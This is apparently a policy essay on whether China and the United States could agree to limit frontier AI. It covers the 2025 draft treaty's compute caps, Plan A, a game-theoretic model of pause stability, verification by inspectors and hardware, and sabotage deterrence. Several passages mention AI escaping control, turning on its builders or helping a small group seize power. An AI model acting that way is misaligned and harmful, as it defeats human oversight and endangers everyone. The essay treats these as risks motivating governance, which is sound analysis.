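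If China proposed a cap on the size of training runs but no inspection of its data centres, that would be strong evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's argument. If it offered to let foreigners monitor the data centres, that would be strong evidence against the charge of cheating, though China might still want the cap to slow the United States. Dodge and Hochberg also say that China will join an AI agreement only to the extent that its leaders see a comparative advantage in it. That is probably true, but it was also true of the Pentagon in the missile-defence talks of 1971.

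### The case that China distrusts limits while it is behind

Chinese strategists, however, are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, according to Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Economist, which reports his view in the same article about the Geneva talks, traces Chinese officials' wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers obtained from China in the nineteenth century. The officials fear that a deal could slow China's development or lock it into second place. Katō Kanji raised much the same objection to the Washington naval limits.

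The Economist paraphrases Zhao in one sentence and does not name the strategists, so this is secondhand evidence about a large and varied group. But it agrees with the Council on Foreign Relations' reporting on military writers, and it explains why Beijing's proposals focus on access and contain little about limits. China Books Review's *Before parity* builds on the same idea, arguing that China is now in the position the Soviet Union once held and that a credible conversation about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

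In the meantime, that essay says the United States should seek agreement on narrower principles. One is a pause for defence, which would give others time to prepare when a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art. China would promise the same restraint if one of its own models took the lead. While American models are ahead, most of the pauses would apply to American companies, so this is one of the few ideas in the debate that would favour the weaker state. The proposal comes from outside the Chinese government.

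If Dodge and Hochberg are right, China's interest in limits should fade as it catches up, since a leading state has less to gain from slowing others. If Zhao is right, that interest should grow, because equal limits would no longer make China's inferiority permanent. The gap in models narrowed before the September 2026 agreement, which loosely fits Zhao's account. But an incident channel is hardly a limit, and the agreement also required a change of mind in Washington. China's lag in chips makes the two explanations harder still to test, because Chinese leaders may feel well behind even when their models are nearly level.

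### Would talking about safety expose China's secrets?

The Economist reports that some people in China are wary of the talks themselves. They suspect that American laboratories use safety concerns to control the development of AI, and fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. The transparency–security trade-off thus arises even without a treaty to verify. A full report on how a model failed a safety test may reveal what the model can do, how its developers trained it and which safeguards don't work.

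An essay in China-US Focus suggests why such fears could stop cooperation early. According to the essay, Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency build trust over time, while Chinese officials more often think trust has to come first. Without it, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology seems to them to carry more risk than benefit. The essay adds that AI is weakening this attitude, because a system that escapes control in one country can do harm in others. American officials have also shown a preference for trust first. In 1987, they cut back their own inspection plan once Soviet inspectors were likely to come.

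If secrecy is China's main concern, it can be expected to agree on definitions and general testing methods but refuse to share test results or incident details. The agenda in Yuyuan Tantian's article is evidence against this, since it includes fixed reporting duties and consequences for ignoring them. An official document with the same agenda would be much stronger evidence than a commentary account citing one unnamed person.

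China might also expect to learn more from incident-reporting rules than it reveals. The most advanced models are American, so the first serious incidents at the frontier may well be American too, and if they had to be reported, Beijing would learn about systems it cannot otherwise examine. Outsiders could not distinguish this information motive from a sincere interest in safety until China had an embarrassing incident of its own to report.

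### Fear of losing control, and the appeal to developing countries

There is decent evidence that Chinese experts take the dangers of AI seriously. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes unofficial talks that Chinese and American scientists and policy experts have quietly held for several years. The talks cover loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to make biological threats. A column in Jewish World Review cites an annual survey by Concordia AI, a research group, which found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

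Researchers don't set policy, though, and the column itself says the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that "AI safety" isn't another name for holding China back. The way the delegation reportedly behaved in Geneva also suggests that in 2024 the government cared more about chips than about safety. A government afraid of losing control of AI would probably restrain its own companies even when that made them lose ground to American ones, and keep attending safety talks while the chip controls remained. China's attendance in the months after the November rule is a fair test of the second expectation.

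China's bid for influence among developing countries explains a wider range of its proposals than any other motive. A right to develop AI, help with computing infrastructure and a new organisation based in Shanghai all offer something to governments that have no frontier models and little prospect of building any. Those governments hold most of the votes at the UN, where Guo wants the main discussion to take place. If influence is the aim, it would matter little that the proposals don't restrain the United States, and American opposition would even help by making China look like the power willing to share.

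China may want influence and have the other motives too, so evidence that it wants influence does not rule them out. This motive would be easiest to see if China had to choose between a large organisation with weak rules and a strict agreement with Washington that left out everyone else, a choice nobody has yet offered it. A government mainly interested in influence would prefer the organisation. One that mainly wanted to slow American AI, or feared an accident, would prefer the agreement, since nearly all the models that worry it come from the United States or from China itself.

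## Could a limit on advanced AI satisfy the state that is behind?

China has asked for international rules on AI without saying what limit on frontier models it would accept. Several researchers have drafted or modelled such limits, mostly with China and the United States in mind. Whether a limit would suit the weaker state depends first on what the limit covers, because a country can be behind by different amounts in chips, training methods and finished models.

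### Compute, research or deployment

Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of compute and doubles every six months. The follower is short of chips, so its largest run uses 25 units and doubles every year. After a year the leader is at 400 and the follower at 50, so the leader's advantage has grown from fourfold to eightfold. A cap of 100 units, set at the start, would stop the leader's runs from growing and let the follower catch up in two years. This kind of limit should appeal to a country in China's position, whose models are a few months behind and whose chips are apparently further behind.

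A limit on research could make the follower's inferiority permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a follower six months behind in methods needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model. Suppose the two countries add a ban on new methods to the cap. Two years later, both train with 100 units of compute, but the follower would need about 170 to match the leader's models, and the ban prohibits the research that could close the gap.

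Governments could instead limit which models companies release, without limiting what laboratories develop. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test and gains 24 points a year, while the follower's scores 88 and gains 18. If nobody may release a model that scores above 100, the follower's products catch up in eight months. By then the leader has an unreleased model that scores 116, so the gap between their best models has grown from 12 points to 16. This arrangement would therefore satisfy the follower's companies more than its military.

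### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and their draft would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

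| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Permitted training with more than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in monitored facilities |
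| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Ban or close monitoring |

Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the main ban only very slowly, but it could pass the threshold for approval in about a week.

The main cap is lower than the amount of computation both countries have already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap allows. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train better ones at that scale, so the United States would largely keep whatever lead it had when the agreement was signed. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan, which is fair because the United States could no longer use its money and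 chips to train better models. The cap would keep China from falling further behind, but it would not give China a way to catch up.

China would have parity with the United States on the Executive Council, the governing body, which would start with those two members and act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Japan never had such a position under the Washington treaty. Once China had signed, the United States could not raise the cap without China's consent.

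The consensus rule also seriously weakens inspections, because the United States and China could each block visits to their own territory. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours, but only if the council approved the visit unanimously. Baruch feared this kind of obstruction in 1946, so he insisted that no country be able to veto punishment.

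States' own intelligence gathering would have to make up for some of that. The parties would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, and not to hide violations from those sensors. Scher and colleagues borrowed this formula from the ABM Treaty. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the technical body would give both of them everything it collected, unfiltered. If China's intelligence services see less of American AI than American services see of China's, the shared data would be worth more to China. Beijing would probably be less happy with the provision that offers asylum to engineers who report violations by their own government.

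### Plan A

The draft would freeze a gap, whereas Plan A aims to close it. Plan A is a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would do it:

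1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The forecasters think this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can enter.
4. They raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate in both countries, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

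The forecasters think China would plausibly agree. It would share American fears about losing control, and it would also be losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The second reason is a clear case of the constraint motive. Kokotajlo goes further in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wants other companies and countries to catch up, and expects them to if progress slows and developers publish how they train their models. China would therefore also gain information from the deal.

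The leader needs a different reason to sign. Kokotajlo describes the plan as a leading power restraining itself, and argues that AI endangers its owner in ways that nuclear weapons don't, because it might turn on the people who built it or help a small group take over the American government. Stopping alone would not protect the United States for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months of a unilateral American pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that forecasts put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 per cent.

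*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see the need for a deal. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, but lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. It argues that a confident, rising country may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. One of the scenario's creators concedes in reply that the argument for China's interest would be weaker if China caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This person adds that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one than the side in front.

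The nuclear record suggests that falling behind makes a state willing to accept a limit only if it expects to remain behind. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1946 but refused a limit because it meant to catch up. Any deal also faces the difficulty that a forecast that makes China more willing to sign tends to make the United States less willing, and vice versa. They might still sign if each believed a different forecast, or if both came to fear the technology more than they feared each other.

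### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rivals and asks when each would rather keep it than cheat. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader has already discovered.

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, diffusion slows down because there is less and less left to copy. In the simplest version, the time the follower takes to catch up is

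$$T = \frac{1}{q}\ln\left(1+\frac{qG}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap, $q$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and $a$ is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. If $q$ is 0.133 and diffusion at first provides 3.9 times as much progress as research, $T$ is 12 months. That is twice the follower's lag, so a leader has more time to respond than its lead suggests.

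Next, suppose both countries agree to pause and one may be cheating. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The values assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Monitoring must therefore make cheating a bad bet, but it can't cost either country more than the 1.5 that it gains by pausing instead of racing. Both conditions hold when

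$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{V_{cheat}-V_{race}}{V_{pause}-V_{race}} \;\le\; \frac{V_{pause}-V_{race}}{c}$$

where $w$ is the number of months a country has to respond and $c$ is the price of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, in expected discoveries per month, and the right side is the most that a country will buy. With these numbers, the logarithm is 0.383 and the right side is 0.056, so each country needs at least 6.9 months to respond.

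The follower's catch-up time falls below 12 months as the pause goes on. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months to discover cheating, at the level that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

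The best monitoring that both countries will pay for takes 18 months on average to detect cheating. The pause therefore stops being stable after 18.9 months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Halving the price of monitoring extends the stable period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. If the follower also matches the leader's safety research, and both countries can verify this, the pause lasts 25.5 months.

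Those dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. Deterrence in the model is also weaker than most governments would want. At the start, monitoring has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheating follower in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive.

In the model, a pause preserves each country's expected share of power, so a follower with poor prospects gains less by pausing. If it expected 40 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the pause would be stable for only 2.9 months. This quantifies the old objection that a limit locks in inferiority. The model also gives a reason not to wait for parity before negotiating. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

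Most of a government's gain from pausing comes from its belief that a pause makes catastrophe less likely. If it put the risk at 10 per cent whatever the two countries did, its gain would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, it would need about 49 months to respond, and no pause would be stable. An American president who regards safety rules mainly as a threat to the country's lead is close to this position. A very high risk can also undermine a pause. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the Plan A forecasters' example, a leading country that discovers cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

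Plan A's pause would last about five years, far longer than any of these periods. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, sees the same problem with accumulating chips. He told Rodriguez that if a deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. So if the deal broke down, the plan would have the countries destroy the data centres built since it was made.

### Who decides when the limit ends?

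The state that is behind wants a cap to last until it has caught up, and the leader may want it lifted by then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an agreement should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped training compute and will raise the cap in steps, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Finke judges each possible condition for raising the cap by how well it tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves the signatories, how easily they can tell when it holds, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. A larger gap between the leader and its rival would allow more attention to the real danger and less to easy verification and precedent, provided the leader cares most about safety. Presumably a leader that is far ahead can wait for better evidence, while one that thinks its rival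 is close behind will want a test that nobody can dispute.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development would be safe. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and the Washington naval treaty required two years'.

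Four months' notice of withdrawal would not help China much. If the United States withdrew, China could use the time to build, but it would resume the race seven months behind and still short of chips. A rule based on safety alone could also lift the cap before China had caught up. The consensus rule in the 2025 draft would protect China better, which is a good reason to expect the United States to resist it.

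### Can anyone count AI?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Limits are hardest to agree on when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded.

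Battleships did well on both counts, since nobody could mistake one for a merchant ship and counting hulls revealed little else. Missiles share technology with space rockets, but a silo has no civilian purpose. AI does badly on both counts. Like the aircraft of the 1920s, it is hard to sort into civilian and military, because the same chips can serve a bank or an army, often with the same model. Inspecting a data centre might also expose the secrets of thousands of customers.

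A cap on training avoids part of this problem because it applies whatever the model is for. Inspectors would need to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, but they would not need to tell military models from civilian ones. Scher and colleagues point out that with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does. Governments could require slow cables in data centres that only run finished models for customers. Rules on AI inside weapons would be much harder to check, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules of that kind.

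Critics of AI treaties object that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because software has no weight and anyone can copy it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute is a good substitute. Chips are physical objects that governments can withhold, their performance is measurable, and only a few companies own enough of them to train frontier models.

This answers only half of the objection, because governments can count chips but what a chip can achieve keeps changing. If training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level at which the 2025 draft requires approval. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the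 compute needed by a factor of about seven.

That is why the draft restricts research, which is far harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such restrictions but leaves open which research they should cover.

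The task has become harder since 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not contribute much to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that described the companies as close to fully automating AI research, according to IFP, an American think tank. If models do the research, tracking 5,000 people is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to know what finished models were working on, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder than detecting new training.

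### What inspectors would learn

Chips and training runs are useful units for a limit only if a rival will let someone check them. Gan's price of monitoring covers money and equipment but leaves out the harm from exposed secrets, which depends on the monitoring method. The trade-off between transparency and security could therefore end a pause sooner, or prevent it.

| Method | What it would show | What else it could reveal | Who would probably gain more |
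|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Total compute | Smuggled chips, the output of Chinese factories, targets for an attack | United States |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside | Whether a large cluster is busy, and some clues about its work | Little about methods | Neither |
| Reading training code and data | Whether a run obeys the rules | How to train a better model | China |
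| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Whether the chips did what their owner said | The model itself, unless the check happens in a sealed system | China, if inspectors handle the model |
| Interviewing researchers | Hidden projects | Unpublished ideas, and people worth recruiting | China for ideas |

The last column is a judgement based on who has more to hide in each field. American companies sold many of the world's AI chips and have records of the buyers, so Washington could use a full count of China's chips to work out how many China had smuggled or made for itself. That would help Washington tighten the export controls that China resents. China might want an amnesty for smuggled chips, or an end to the controls, before it opened its data centres.

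Information about methods would flow the other way. Under the 2025 draft, a company planning any training run above 10²² operations must show inspectors all its code and data. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors may not take data away, but an expert can remember a good idea after seeing it. The draft also includes a list of approved training techniques. If the list included the best American techniques, China could learn what works and close the gap in methods. If the United States kept them off, its own companies could not use them in larger runs.

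Of the weaker states in these cases, China might have the strongest motive to seek information through a treaty, since inspections could help it catch up as well as reassure it. American companies would probably fight the inspections for the same reason. Plan A openly accepts this drawback and would make AI research transparent to everyone. China might still not welcome the exchange. Some people in China already distrust safety talks, and foreign auditors in military or intelligence data centres would alarm both governments. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at such sites, though they admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

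Hardware could limit what each side learns, much as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk did. A device attached to a network cable might record a coded summary of the traffic, and a trusted machine could later repeat part of the work. Inspectors would need to know only whether the results matched. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this kind that Amodo built on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo is an engineering firm with an obvious interest in the idea. The paper also describes a test site run by a startup, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

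None of this technology is ready to support a treaty. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that chip owners could probably get round remote monitoring, so until better devices existed, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. The contributor who described Plan A thought the technology would take another one to two years. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the Plan A forecasters expect the equipment to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

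Undeclared chips are a separate problem. Plan A allows for 1.5 per cent of chips staying hidden, and puts the chance of a secret project winning at less than 10 per cent. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website objected that China wouldn't need to win, because signing and cheating would slow the United States anyway. That is true, but China would also have placed nearly all its own chips under American audit. Cheating would be worthwhile only if China valued slowing the United States more than using those chips.

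### Threatening sabotage instead of signing

A state that is behind might try to hold the leader back without a treaty. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* reports on a paper by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In their account, rivals would answer any bid for dominance with espionage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. According to Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, rivals have reason to attack because a leader that pushes ahead may either lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate them.

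The arrangement appeals to a weaker state because the leader has to hold back even though the weaker state admits no inspectors and accepts no cap. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes the hope that development would then proceed more slowly, on terms the rivals at least tacitly accepted, but notes that this depends entirely on whether the threat is credible.

There are good reasons to doubt that a limit would satisfy the state that is behind. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back by six. The follower is still a month behind, and if the leader retaliates in kind, the gap returns to seven months. The threat of an attack can therefore discourage the leader from a final sprint, but attacking gains the follower little unless it escapes retaliation.

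The weaker state also has to know when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch. The evidence of a dangerous advance in AI might be a disagreement among experts. A state that relied on sabotage would need excellent intelligence about the leader's laboratories. A weaker state may not have that intelligence, but cooperative monitoring could provide it.

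Some proposed treaties include a threat to destroy compute. Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's compute if it accepted the loss of its own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that vulnerable data centres might invite a first strike instead of preventing one, because a government that feared losing them would feel pressure to act early. Friedman adds that China might destroy everyone's chips to improve its relative position, if its economy depended less on them than America's did.

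### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier AI to give up and no means to threaten anyone else's. Both plans would have them follow rules that the United States and China wrote. Under the 2025 draft, countries that joined could use AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out would lose access to them. In Plan A, other countries become observers with little or no vote, and in return receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Friedman complains that the plan treats some countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states.

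A few of the states that are behind in AI still have leverage over its development. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Scher and colleagues leave room on the Executive Council for states with this kind of leverage. Such states could press for a limit by selling only to buyers who agreed to inspections. This would be a considerable risk, since Taiwan depends on American protection and both countries would lose business.

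Governments without that leverage could help with verification. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity to do this. Inspectors from such countries might serve as the trusted third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest, but small countries would have to protect secrets from the world's two strongest intelligence services.
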